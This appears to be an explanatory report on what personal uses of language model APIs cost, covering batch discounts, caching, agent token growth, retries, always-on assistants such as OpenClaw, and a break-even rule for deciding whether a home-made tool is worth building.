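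The saving on a whole job is less than 95%, because caching doesn't make new input or output cheaper. Suppose you want to transcribe 5,000 pages of old handwritten letters, and you send 3,000 tokens of instructions with each page to explain who the relatives were and how to spell the village names. At 1,000 tokens per page image and 400 tokens per transcription, the job would cost $60 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the normal rate, half of it for reading the same instructions 5,000 times. Batch processing would bring the total down to $30, and adding perfect caching would bring it to about $16.

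Caching is unlikely to work for every request in a batch. Many requests may start before the provider has stored the shared text, and others may run after the stored copy has expired. Anthropic recommends its one-hour cache for batches because they often take longer than five minutes, when the default cache expires. Shortening the instructions would help as much without a cache.

### Two large jobs

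The owner of a website for data jobs used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano to write short summaries of about 60,000 old job postings and pick out the salary, type of job and technologies mentioned in each. This cost $10 in batch mode, or about a sixtieth of a cent per posting. Batches usually came back in 10 to 15 minutes. The results contained some mistakes, which the owner found acceptable.

Without the discount, the job would have cost about $20. To save $10, the owner had to write code that builds the files, checks on each batch, records its progress in a database and stops cleanly when OpenAI's queue is full. That is a lot of work for a single run, but it makes more sense for a website that keeps receiving new postings, since the same code can process those too.

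The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the captions of 1.4 million television news broadcasts, more than 10 billion words, and list the stories in each broadcast. In *Behind The Scenes*, the project reports that the captions came to 38 billion input tokens, which cost $5,693 to read at the batch rate of $0.15 per million.

That figure covers only the reading. Writing the catalogue cost another $17,322 and the model's reasoning $15,861, both at $1.25 per million tokens. GDELT couldn't save money by switching off the reasoning, because the model then made up a lot of material. The three amounts add up to about $38,900, but GDELT puts the total at $42,900 and doesn't explain the difference. An earlier run on three cable news channels is easier to check. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini To Catalog 16 Years Of 24/7 Coverage* gives its token counts.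 At the same batch rates, they come to within 1% of the stated cost of $12,783.

The large run would have cost about $39,000 more at full price, and saving that much would justify almost any amount of programming. But individuals rarely have anywhere near 10 billion words. Someone who has typed 300 words in a diary every day for 50 years has about 5.5 million, and GPT-6 Luna could read them all for 73 cents.

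### When it matters to one person

Batch processing halves the running cost, so the amount saved depends on how large that cost is. For the photo library on Luna, it saves $2.65, which few people would accept as pay for an hour's work. The table gives the saving for this job and two others, using prices from late November 2026 and assuming no reasoning. The letters job uses the same 5,000 pages, but without the long instructions. The nightly digest summarises 100 articles of about 1,500 words, each in 100 tokens.

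| Job | Saved on a small model | Saved on a middle model | Saved on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 photo captions | $2.65 | $53 | $212 |
| 5,000 handwritten pages | $0.75 | $15 | $60 |
| Nightly digest, for a year | $4.56 | $91 | $365 |

Each of these savings would probably justify an hour of extra work with a frontier model, but none would with a small model, which is a more sensible choice for captioning beach photos. Difficult handwriting is a better reason to pay for a stronger model, and at half price someone might transcribe a whole collection of letters instead of only the most interesting ones.

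Flex is usually the better way to get the discount on a one-off personal job, because adding one setting to a script and a few lines to retry failed requests might take only ten minutes. But providers also give batch requests their own, higher limits on how much a customer can send in a given time, while Google counts Flex requests towards the ordinary limits. For a new customer with low limits, a batch may finish a large archive sooner as well as more cheaply.

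None of this helps people who do everything in a chat window on a monthly plan, because the discounts apply to the API.

Plenty of personal work can wait a day, such as processing old letters, diaries, scanned recipes and boxes of photos. A nightly digest of news or newsletters can also run as a batch job, and once someone has set up the script, it saves money every night without further effort. The job should go in early the evening before, because a summary that arrives after breakfast is much less useful. A digest is also small for a batch job. Google Cloud advises against batches of fewer than 1,000 requests, because starting one up takes most of the time.

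Conversation, live translation and questions from someone standing in a shop can't wait. Tasks with several dependent steps are also a bad fit for batches, even when nobody is in a hurry. To plan a trip, a model might look up trains, then choose a hotel near the right station, then check the opening hours of nearby museums. Each step needs the previous answer, so each has to go in a separate batch. Five steps could take five days if every batch used its full 24 hours, or five hours if each took one. Google recommends its Flex tier for such chains, and at 1 to 15 minutes a step, the same plan would take between 5 and 75 minutes.

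## Why can a task cost more while tokens get cheaper?

If the price per token falls by a factor of five but a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI testing. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose even as the price of reaching a given score fell, because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Running some of them on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, cost thousands of dollars.

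Tasks use more tokens when models reason before answering, when agents reread their own history at every step, and when a failed job has to start again. These add few tokens to a photo caption but may add many to the work of a personal assistant that runs all day.

### Reasoning

Many models have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at each of their settings on exam questions and computer tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the extra reasoning wasn't needed, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

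Reasoning tokens account for only part of the extra cost. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest setting to $1.24 at the highest. The average number of steps also rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

Switching reasoning off can raise the cost of a task for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 with a little, and cost 4.6 times as much with none. This applies to agents, which can make up for poor planning by taking more steps, but not to a model that summarises an email in one go.

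Higher effort settings usually solve more tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its "high" setting and 73 at the next setting up. Each task ran only once per setting, so the three-task difference could easily be luck.

Whether reasoning is worth paying for depends on what a mistake would cost. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigned a dollar cost to errors and found that reasoning models were better value on hard maths questions once a wrong answer cost more than $0.20. That threshold is probably lower now that tokens are cheaper. A bad caption on a beach photo costs almost nothing, while a wrong figure on a tax form could cost far more than 20 cents.

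### Agents reread everything

A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so each time an agent calls it during a job, the agent's software has to send the instructions, all the previous steps and the latest result.

Suppose an agent plans a weekend trip in 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and gets back a 2,500-token web page, so the history grows by 3,000 tokens.

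| Step | Tokens read at this step | Of which already read before | Total read so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 19,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 37,000 | 34,000 | 235,000 |
| 15 | 52,000 | 49,000 | 465,000 |
| 20 | 67,000 | 64,000 | 770,000 |

The model reads 770,000 tokens in order to write 10,000. In general, for a job with k steps that starts with s tokens and adds g tokens per step,

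total input = k × s + g × k(k − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. A 40-step version of the trip would need 2.74 million input tokens, more than three and a half times as many.

At the full input price, the 20-step job would cost $3.28 on Claude Opus 5.5. Caching cuts that to 68 cents: 34 cents for storing the new text as it arrives, 20 cents for output and 14 cents for 703,000 tokens of cache reads. Cache reads are 90% of the tokens in this job but 21% of the bill.

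As a job gets longer, cache reads come to make up most of the bill. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* calculates the cost of a session that starts at 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per step. On Claude Opus 5, cache reads made up 45% of the $2.32 bill after 20 steps and 76% of the $21.34 bill after 100. *expensively quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, breaks down a real conversation that cost $12.93. Cache reads were half the cost by the time the history reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end.

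Woolf's estimate is higher still, with cache reads making up 96 to 99% of token spending in agentic coding. That range fits their share of tokens better than their share of cost, since in Alderson's 100-step session they account for 98% of the tokens but 76% of the cost.

The cached rate can matter more than the advertised price. On 1 September Anthropic cut the cached rate of its frontier model from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its input and output prices unchanged. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. With Alderson's shares, the saving would be 34% on the 20-step session and 57% on the 100-step one. That is still a large price cut, and it would not appear in a table of input and output prices.

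Long histories can also push a prompt past OpenAI's 272,000-token threshold, where the input price doubles. In Alderson's example, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly cheaper than Claude Opus 5 after 20 steps and 70% more expensive after 100.

The number of calls matters as much as the length of the history, so returning a long document in one tool call costs less than returning it in five pieces. Alderson estimates that 10% fewer steps would cut the cost by about 16%. Starting a new conversation for each new job also helps, because the user no longer pays for the agent to reread the old one.

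The cost of an agent's work is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 software problems to agents running on eight models, with four attempts at each. These jobs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The most expensive attempt at a problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results, and in the expensive attempts agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

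Bai and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own token use before starting. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never rose above 0.39. Experts' ratings of how long a problem would take a programmer were also only a rough guide. Of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Anyone who runs an agent on an API account should set a spending limit.

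### Paying for failures

Failed attempts cost money too, so the useful measure is the cost per completed task, which is total spending, including failures, divided by the number of tasks that succeed. If each attempt costs 10 cents and half of them work, each completed task costs 20 cents.

Retrying failed tasks can raise the average cost of a completed task. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple example in which half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If an attempt costs 10 cents, trying every task once completes half of them, at an average of 20 cents each. Nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises the completion rate only to 59%, and the average cost rises to about 25 cents. Each extra completion costs about 56 cents. If all the tasks were equally difficult, retrying would leave the average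 cost unchanged.

Huang then looked at recorded attempts by a GPT-5 agent on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions cost $3.02 each on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. Cost per completion rose less, by 24%, for agents handling airline and telecom customers. Every retry in these records started from scratch, so a person who tells the agent what went wrong might get better results.

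Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones, because agents tend to keep trying. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of agents on a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, while the median successful run used 81,510.

Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort setting and retried at a higher one only after a failure. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting, and it cost less on most of the closed models. But the method needs an automatic test of whether an attempt worked. Programmers often have one, but a person has to read a holiday plan to judge it, and a few minutes of that person's time are worth more than the tokens.

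### Evidence that tasks are getting cheaper

The cost of a fixed task has usually been falling, even after counting all the tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Erol and colleagues (2025) that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold a year on a harder set.

When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, it said the model could match the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, and nearly nine times as fast. Most of that saving probably came from the price cut. Luna had cost five times as much the day before, so the same task would have cost about 30% of what it did on the older models. GPT-6 Luna has since halved the price again, which would bring that figure to 3% or less if it uses the same number of tokens.

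OpenAI also credits models that "take a more direct path through work" and software that stops agents from repeating finished steps. It has an interest in saying so, but Bai and colleagues found large differences in token use between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that every model solved, so it wasn't due to the other models taking on harder work.

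A model with cheap tokens may need more steps to finish a task. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest token price in the test, needed the most calls, averaging 78 per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 56 and finished in a third of the time. But the extra steps may not matter much now that prices differ so widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. Even if Luna took 40% more steps, which would roughly double the tokens it read, it would still be far cheaper, provided it could do the job.

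Stronger models may be worth the money when a job has to work every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, giving each model 20 attempts per task. GPT-5.4 cost $0.131 per success and Claude Opus 5 cost $0.475, or 3.6 times as much. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts gives $6.80 for GPT-5.4 and $13.30 for Opus 5, less than twice as much. These figures imply that about 70% of Opus 5's successes were on tasks it always solved, compared with under 40% for GPT-5.4. Someone who wants a bill paid on time every month should care more about the cost per task solved every time than the cost per success.

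### An assistant that wakes every half hour

Imagine a personal assistant that checks your email and calendar every 30 minutes. Each time it wakes, it reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes about you and recent messages. That is 48 wakes a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month, and 28.8 million input tokens. The monthly cost of the input would be

- $115.20 on Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million tokens
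- $5.76 on Claude Opus 5.5 if every read came from the cache, at $0.20
- $2.88 on GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10

Writing 500 tokens per wake, mostly reasoning, would add $14.40 on Opus 5.5 and 36 cents on Luna. The real total could be several times higher, because the assistant sends the 20,000 tokens with every request, and it makes three requests if it opens the inbox, then the calendar, then replies.

The $5.76 figure is hard to reach because Anthropic's default five-minute cache would expire long before the next wake. Storing the text again at every wake, at $5 per million tokens, would bring the monthly cost to $144, more than with no caching.

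The one-hour cache would solve this. Storing the text costs $8 per million tokens, but according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each read renews the cache for free, so waking the assistant every half hour would keep it from expiring. The month would cost about $5.92. If the assistant stopped overnight, storing the text again each morning would cost 16 cents.

The cached text must also be identical from the first token onwards. If the software puts the current time at the top of the prompt, everything after it counts as new. New emails aren't in the cache, so even with a well-designed assistant, some of the input would be charged at the full rate.

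### What people have paid

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a computer into an assistant of this kind, which people can message through WhatsApp or Telegram. By default, it wakes every 30 minutes, or every hour for some people who log in through Anthropic. Each wake, or "heartbeat", sends the main conversation's full history by default, which is about 100,000 tokens according to OpenClaw's documentation. Sending that much to Opus 5.5 every 30 minutes without caching would cost $576 a month. A setting that starts a fresh session for each heartbeat reduces the history to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which would cost between $12 and $29 a month.

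Reported bills fit this pattern. Kondrashov's *How Much Does OpenClaw Cost?* puts the bill at $200 to $260 a month for a top model with the default heartbeat, and around $30 for people who send simple work to cheaper models. Kondrashov works in marketing at Kilo, an AI company, so he isn't a neutral source. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a first-hand account of running OpenClaw, warns that an expensive model can easily use $50 in a day and that badly configured heartbeats have cost people $20 overnight. It adds that a $10-a-month subscription to a cheaper model covers a lot of use. Notebookcheck reported a one-day bill of $380.

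*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 posts by OpenClaw users. In the posts about what the agent consumed and billed, users got what they wanted only 35% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the 18 features studied. They objected to paying for things they hadn't asked for, and rarely to the price itself. One example was "48 heartbeats a day" at a mid-range model's price to check whether anything was scheduled. One user found that sending the word "test" used more than 100,000 input tokens.

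These reports probably overstate the typical bill, since people are more likely to post about unexpectedly high ones. Many also predate this autumn's price cuts.

The largest OpenClaw bills have little to do with household use. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who now works at OpenAI, posted a bill of $1.3 million for 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. It covered about 100 coding agents that a team of three used to develop the software, and OpenAI paid. In October he said he had spent $10 million in a month, again at OpenAI's expense (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). The smaller bill works out to about 79,000 tokens per request, which shows how much agents reread.

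### Uses that still depend on the price

The table gives the cost of several personal uses over 30 days. The email and trip-planning rows include output, and the others count only input at the uncached rate. The camera sends one frame per second, and each frame counts as 258 tokens, the same as a picture in the earlier photo library example.

| Use | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising 20 emails a day | $0.07 | $2.64 |
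| One 20-step planning job a day, with caching | $0.56 | $20 |
| Half-hourly assistant, 20,000 tokens per wake | $2.88 | $115 |
| Half-hourly assistant, 100,000 tokens per wake | $14.40 | $576 |
| Home camera, one frame per second | $67 | $2,675 |

Email summaries and a planning job run a few times a year are cheap enough on either model that another price cut would hardly change anyone's mind about using them. The always-on assistant is affordable on a small model and expensive on a strong one, so its owner has to consider both the price and whether the small model is good enough to trust with an inbox. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a history slightly over 100,000 tokens would also trigger the higher rate for long prompts, raising the $14.40 cost to $72.

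Good design can save more money than a price cut. Ordinary software can check for new mail at no cost and call the model only when something arrives. OpenClaw already skips a heartbeat if its checklist is empty or none of the listed tasks is due.

Video is expensive because every second adds tokens, even when nothing happens. Reading 100 hours of old family videos at one frame per second would take 93 million tokens and cost $9 on Luna or $372 on Opus 5.5. The home camera runs all the time, so even Luna, the small model, costs $67 a month, more than many people would pay to find out when a parcel arrives. If the camera used a motion sensor and sent 200 frames a day, the monthly cost would fall to 15 cents on Luna and about $6 on Opus 5.5.

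## When is a personal use worth building?

A home camera is worth $67 a month if its owner would pay that much to know that a parcel has arrived. Captioning a photo library costs only about $5, but somebody has to spend an evening writing the script, and the captions may not be worth that time. The model's charge is only one of the expenses, and the time the owner spends is often worth much more.

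### A break-even rule

A tool is worth building if

N × (v − c − w·r − e·L) > w × (B + U)

where

- N is the number of items the tool will process before its owner stops using it
- v is the value of one good result, meaning the most the owner would pay for it
- c is the running cost, which is what the model charges for one item
- r is the number of minutes the owner spends checking each result
- w is the value of one minute of the owner's time
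- e is the error rate, the share of results that are wrong and slip past the owner
- L is the loss from one such error, including the value of the good result the owner didn't get
- B is the number of minutes it takes to build the tool
- U is the number of minutes of upkeep over the tool's life

The left side is what the tool earns in use, and the right side is the cost of making it and keeping it working. Rearranging the rule gives the smallest job that justifies the effort:

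N > w × (B + U) / (v − c − w·r − e·L)

A bigger job makes sense only if each result is worth more than it costs. If each result is worth less, a bigger job loses more money.

The hardest number to estimate is v, because personal results such as captions for your own holiday photos have no market price. The cost of doing the job by hand sets an upper limit. In *I Made AI Sort a Decade of My Bad Photos* (2026), a blogger wanted to find the pictures with people in them among 8,271 photos, and guessed that this would take 10 to 15 hours by hand. At $20 an hour, that is 2.4 to 3.6 cents per photo. The blogger did not intend to do it by hand, which suggests that the result was worth less than that.

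### What an hour is worth

The examples below value time at $20 an hour, or about 33 cents a minute. Economists estimate such figures by observing how people trade money for time. In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) used two experiments in which the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times customers saw in its app. The data cover 14.8 million sessions in 13 American cities. Raising the price by 10% cut demand by about 5.9%, while making the wait 10% longer cut it by about 0.4%. By calculating the price rise that would reduce demand as much as a given delay, they valued waiting time at $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, roughly the median wage after tax.

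That is about $25 in 2023 dollars. The official figures are a little lower. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT, 2024) tells grant applicants to value personal travel time at $19.40 an hour, and waiting or walking time at twice that. California's transport department, Caltrans, gives a newer federal figure of $21.80, in 2024 dollars. So $20 an hour is a reasonable round number for an average American, and people in high-wage cities value their time more highly.

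### Captions worth a fifth of a cent

Suppose the owner of 70,000 photos would pay $0.002 for each caption, or $140 for a searchable library. They don't plan to check the captions, and a bad one only makes a photo hard to find, so r and e·L are both close to zero. The script takes three hours to write, which costs $60, and needs no upkeep because it runs once.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay*. With the same 258 input and 100 output tokens as before, a caption would have cost about $0.0056, nearly three times what it was worth. The owner would have lost $251 on the library even if the script had taken no time to write.

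On GPT-6 Luna a caption costs about $0.00008. Captioning the library then yields 70,000 × ($0.002 − $0.00008), or about $135, which leaves $75 after paying for the three hours. The table repeats the calculation for other models in this report, at their prices on the dates shown.

| Model | Cost of 70,000 captions | Value minus running cost | After $60 of building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $391 | −$251 | −$311 |
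| GPT-4o, October 2024 | $115 | $25 | −$35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $1.73 | $138 | $78 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | $106 | $34 | −$26 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | $5.31 | $135 | $75 |

With a three-hour build, the project breaks even when a caption costs about $0.0011. The cheapest models fell below that price in 2024, within a year of GPT-4 Turbo's launch. Price cuts since then could have added at most $1.73 to the project's net value, though better captions also raise v. With Sol at the half-price batch rate, the project would come out $27 ahead, but an extra hour spent writing the batch code would reduce that to $7.

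On Luna, the three hours of work pay off only for someone with more than about 31,000 photos. The blogger had 8,271, for which captions at this value would return about $16, not enough to cover one hour of work.

All of this depends on the guess about v, because low prices matter most for results that people want only slightly. If a caption were worth 2.4 cents, the low end of the blogger's estimate for sorting by hand, the library would have been worth captioning even at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, with about $1,300 left before subtracting the value of the building time.

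### Fifty letters a year

Now take somebody who writes 50 letters a year to landlords, insurers and schools, and who would pay $2 to have each one drafted. Checking a draft takes three minutes, which costs $1 and catches every mistake. The model charges 1 cent per letter, about the price of 1,000 input and 800 output tokens on a mid-priced model. If the tool lasts a year, it earns

50 × ($2.00 − $0.01 − $1.00) = $49.50

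Three hours of building cost $60, so the tool loses $10.50. If the model's price falls by a factor of ten, to 0.1 cent, the loss shrinks by only 45 cents. If the build takes one hour instead of three, it costs $20, and the loss becomes a gain of $29.50. Cutting the checking from three minutes to two would save $16.67 a year, which is also enough to cover the three-hour version's loss.

A second year of use would also make the tool worth building, provided it needed no upkeep. With an hour of upkeep each year, it would take just over two years to recover the three hours.

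Coding assistants can shorten builds. In *i vibe coded an ai photo organizer for lychee* (2025), a programmer had Anthropic's Claude Code write a tool that describes the photos in a personal gallery and suggests albums for them. The programmer counts it among "useful stuff I wouldn't have found time to write by hand." The programmer still had to decide how the tool should work, write the specification and revise it along the way, so B shrank a lot but didn't reach zero.

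The letter-writer also has an option that needs no building at all, which is to paste the details into an ordinary chat window. Suppose this takes m minutes more per letter than a purpose-built tool would, and the drafts need the same checking. If we ignore the cent or so for the model, the tool beats the chat window only if

N × m > B + U

The value of the letter and the value of time both cancel, so the tool is worth building if it saves more minutes than it takes to build. If pasting takes one extra minute per letter, the tool saves 50 minutes a year, less than even the one-hour build takes. To make up for a three-hour build within a year, it would have to save 3.6 minutes per letter. A script for the photo library is worth writing because it takes three hours, while uploading 70,000 photos by hand at ten seconds each would take 194 hours.

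### What a price cut can change

A price cut can save a user at most the current bill, N × c. For the photos at GPT-4 Turbo's rates, that bill was $391, so price determined whether the use was worth building. The bill for the letters is 50 cents a year, so even free tokens would hardly matter.

Human attention is expensive by comparison. At $20 an hour, ten seconds costs 5.6 cents, as much as about 730 captions on Luna. Glancing at each caption for five seconds would take 97 hours and cost over $1,900, but the captions are worth only $140. If a person has to look at every result, each one needs to be worth at least several cents, and at that value a small model's charge is negligible.

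Cheaper tokens therefore open up uses with many items that are each worth little and don't need checking, such as captions or tagging twenty years of old email. The home camera is still too expensive. If its owner would pay $10 a month, the $67 bill on Luna has to fall almost sevenfold, which a motion sensor would achieve today. Falling prices alone would take a little over a year at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions overall. They would take three and a half years at the much slower rate found for weak models, which is probably closer for spotting parcels.

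For tasks that come up rarely and need a careful look, whether a tool is worth building depends on the time spent building and checking, and using a chat window is often the better choice.

### When mistakes are expensive

Suppose the 50 letters dispute bills, and a wrong date or amount costs an average of $50 in lost refunds and late fees. If 5% of the drafts contain such a mistake, the expected loss per unchecked letter, e·L, is $2.50, more than the $2 the letter is worth. The three-minute check costs $1, so it is worth doing. If the letters are thank-you notes and a mistake costs $2, e·L is only 10 cents. Skipping the check then raises the tool's yearly net value from $49.50 to $94.50, enough to cover the cost of the three-hour build.

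Some mistakes are so expensive that a tool isn't worth building even with checking. For example, if a tool that reads doses from photos of medicine labels still gets one reading in 1,000 wrong after a check, and a wrong dose costs $5,000 on average, e·L is $5 per label. Having a label read is worth less than that to almost everyone.

L is easier to estimate by multiplying the cost of a consequence by the chance that the error leads to it, as Zellinger and Thomson do in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They put the price of a wrong medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that a given error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so it is much too low from the patient's side. At home, a $600 tax penalty and a 1 in 20 chance that the tax office notices the mistake would give an L of $30.

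Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. They are right about the disputed bills. Each letter would cost about 4 cents with a frontier model and about a twentieth of a cent with a small one, so the frontier model pays for itself if it prevents one $50 mistake in every 1,250 letters. The advice fails for captions, because a frontier model costs 0.6 cents per caption and each caption is worth 0.2 cents.

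Erol, El and colleagues (2025) found the same split in test results in *Cost-of-Pass*. They compared models by the cost of a correct answer, counting failed attempts, and assumed that a paid expert would take over any problem where that was cheaper. On two-digit addition, a correct answer cost $0.000048 with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 400 times as much with the reasoning model o1. On hard competition maths, it cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini, because so many of the small model's problems went to the expert. The measure leaves out the time spent checking answers, which the letter-writer can't ignore.

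Owners can also check only some of the results. For example, a tax return might involve 1,000 receipts, of which the AI misreads 2%. Checking a receipt takes half a minute and costs 17 cents, so it is worth doing only where a misreading would cost more than about $8. Someone might check the 100 largest receipts for $17 instead of all 1,000 for $167.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the general case for ranking results this way. Its score combines the chance that an answer is wrong, the harm the error would do, whether the reviewer could act on it, and how long the review would take. In a test where reviewers could look at only 20% of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by the chance of error alone on the main measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, but that result rests on the researchers' assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer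 can act on. For household jobs, the harm from an error is often easier to judge than its likelihood, because a receipt shows the amount at stake but not the model's chance of misreading it.

### The same sum for firms

Firms face a similar calculation with much larger numbers. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, and compares the wages paid for each with the cost of a computer vision system that could do it equally well. The paper calls the break-even point the "minimum viable scale", which corresponds to the smallest worthwhile N in the rule above.

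Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of the job, so automating it could save about $14,000 a year. Even with free data and computing, the cheapest system they considered needs $165,000 of engineering and $122,840 a year in maintenance. Over its five-year life, at their 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $723,000 and save about $64,000.

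Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms would find it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that account for 23% of what they pay workers for such tasks, or 49% with the cheapest kind of system. They assumed a graphics chip that rents for 34 cents an hour and can process about 50 million images in that time. Varying the rent from 10 cents to $1 changed the results less than varying the cost of engineering or data, or the accuracy that the task required. For most firms, as for the letter-writer, the running cost was already too small to matter.

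Sharing a system made the biggest difference. If one system could do each task for the whole American economy, the share worth automating rose to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because selling one product to thousands of firms is slow and expensive, and a system trained for one workplace may not suit another. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, by members of the team, describes a burst of automation in tasks where it already pays, then a slower phase that depends on new business models or much lower costs.

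Several of the same researchers later dropped the assumption that a machine must take over the whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets each firm choose how much to automate. Good accuracy is fairly cheap and near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so it is often cheapest to automate part of the work and leave the rest to a person. The researchers found that firms acting individually would automate 10.8% of vision-task pay, including 8.4 points through partial automation. Over 99.99% of firms, most of them small, would automate nothing. That share would be 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry shared systems. The 10.8% comes from a different model than the earlier 23%, so the lower number doesn't mean automation became less attractive.

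A household has even less scale than a bakery, and no family would pay $165,000 for a system to automate its own tasks. But general models can now describe a beach photo without training on the owner's pictures, which removes the cost of collecting data. A chat window or a photo app with built-in search is also a shared system of the kind Svanberg and colleagues described, with its development cost spread over millions of users.

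Their doubts about general models still apply to some personal jobs. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photos. No outside model would have been trained on those parts. Similarly, a general model can recognise a woman on a beach but can't identify her as your aunt. Li and colleagues also found that complicated sorting is harder to automate. With a small training budget, a system could replace about 80% of the labour in a task with two categories and 35% in one with 500. The blogger's task, deciding whether a photo shows a person or a landscape, has only two categories.

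### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every minute of building against the tool, but many people enjoy making tools. If the letter-writer would enjoy three hours with a coding assistant as much as whatever else they would have done that evening, the building time counts as zero and the tool is worth the full $49.50. Using a single value of time is also a simplification. In the Lyft data, an hour was worth 50% more at peak commuting times than off-peak, and 10% more on weekdays than at weekends. Checking drafts is rarely fun, so it may deserve a higher w than building.

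Some people also have reasons to build that are hard to price. The developer of *Indexatron*, a program that describes family photos, presents it as a science experiment and didn't want to upload decades of family pictures to another company's servers. The program runs open models on the developer's own machine. The rule can count privacy as part of L only if the owner is willing to put a dollar figure on it.

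Building a tool also teaches the owner how to build the next one. If the letter-writer's first tool takes three hours to build and the experience cuts a later one from three hours to one, the two hours saved are worth $40, which more than covers the $10.50 lost on the first tool.

Other benefits appear only after the tool exists. Someone who captions their photos to make them searchable may find that the captions also help to spot duplicates or date unlabelled prints. Before building the tool, people can only guess at such benefits. A one-in-five chance of a new use worth $100 adds $20 to the project's expected value, which offsets one hour of building time at $20 an hour.

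It is just as easy to overestimate N. If the letter-writer builds the one-hour tool, uses it 15 times and goes back to the chat window, the tool will have been worth $14.85 and cost $20. Drafting the first few letters in a chat window, or uploading twenty photos by hand to caption them, takes a few minutes and gives a much better idea of both v and N before anyone writes code.

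## What does a personal tool cost apart from tokens?

The photo script's three hours of building and the letter-writer's three-minute check were guesses, and real tools vary far more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs of replacing bought software with a home-made tool. Someone has to write the tool, verify it, move the data into it, host it and maintain it. The list also includes the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. It was written for organisations and gives no figures. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs by themselves, have clearly made writing the tool cheaper, but Malo and colleagues treat their effect on the other costs as an open question.

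### What one person can make

People made software for themselves long before AI. In *Software for One*, Meiklejohn (2026) remembers parents with no computing jobs who wrote small BASIC programs on a Commodore to automate dull parts of their work. *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (2020), by the novelist Robin Sloan, describes a messaging app he made for his family when the one they used shut down. Four people downloaded it. The app took him about a week to make, although he had been programming for most of his life and used a free open-source component for the camera. He spent roughly half of that time on code-signing, which Apple uses to verify who made an app before an iPhone will run it. He has since written scripts that print shipping labels, manage an olive oil company's subscriptions and send notifications to his family (*Welcome to puzzlespace*, 2025).

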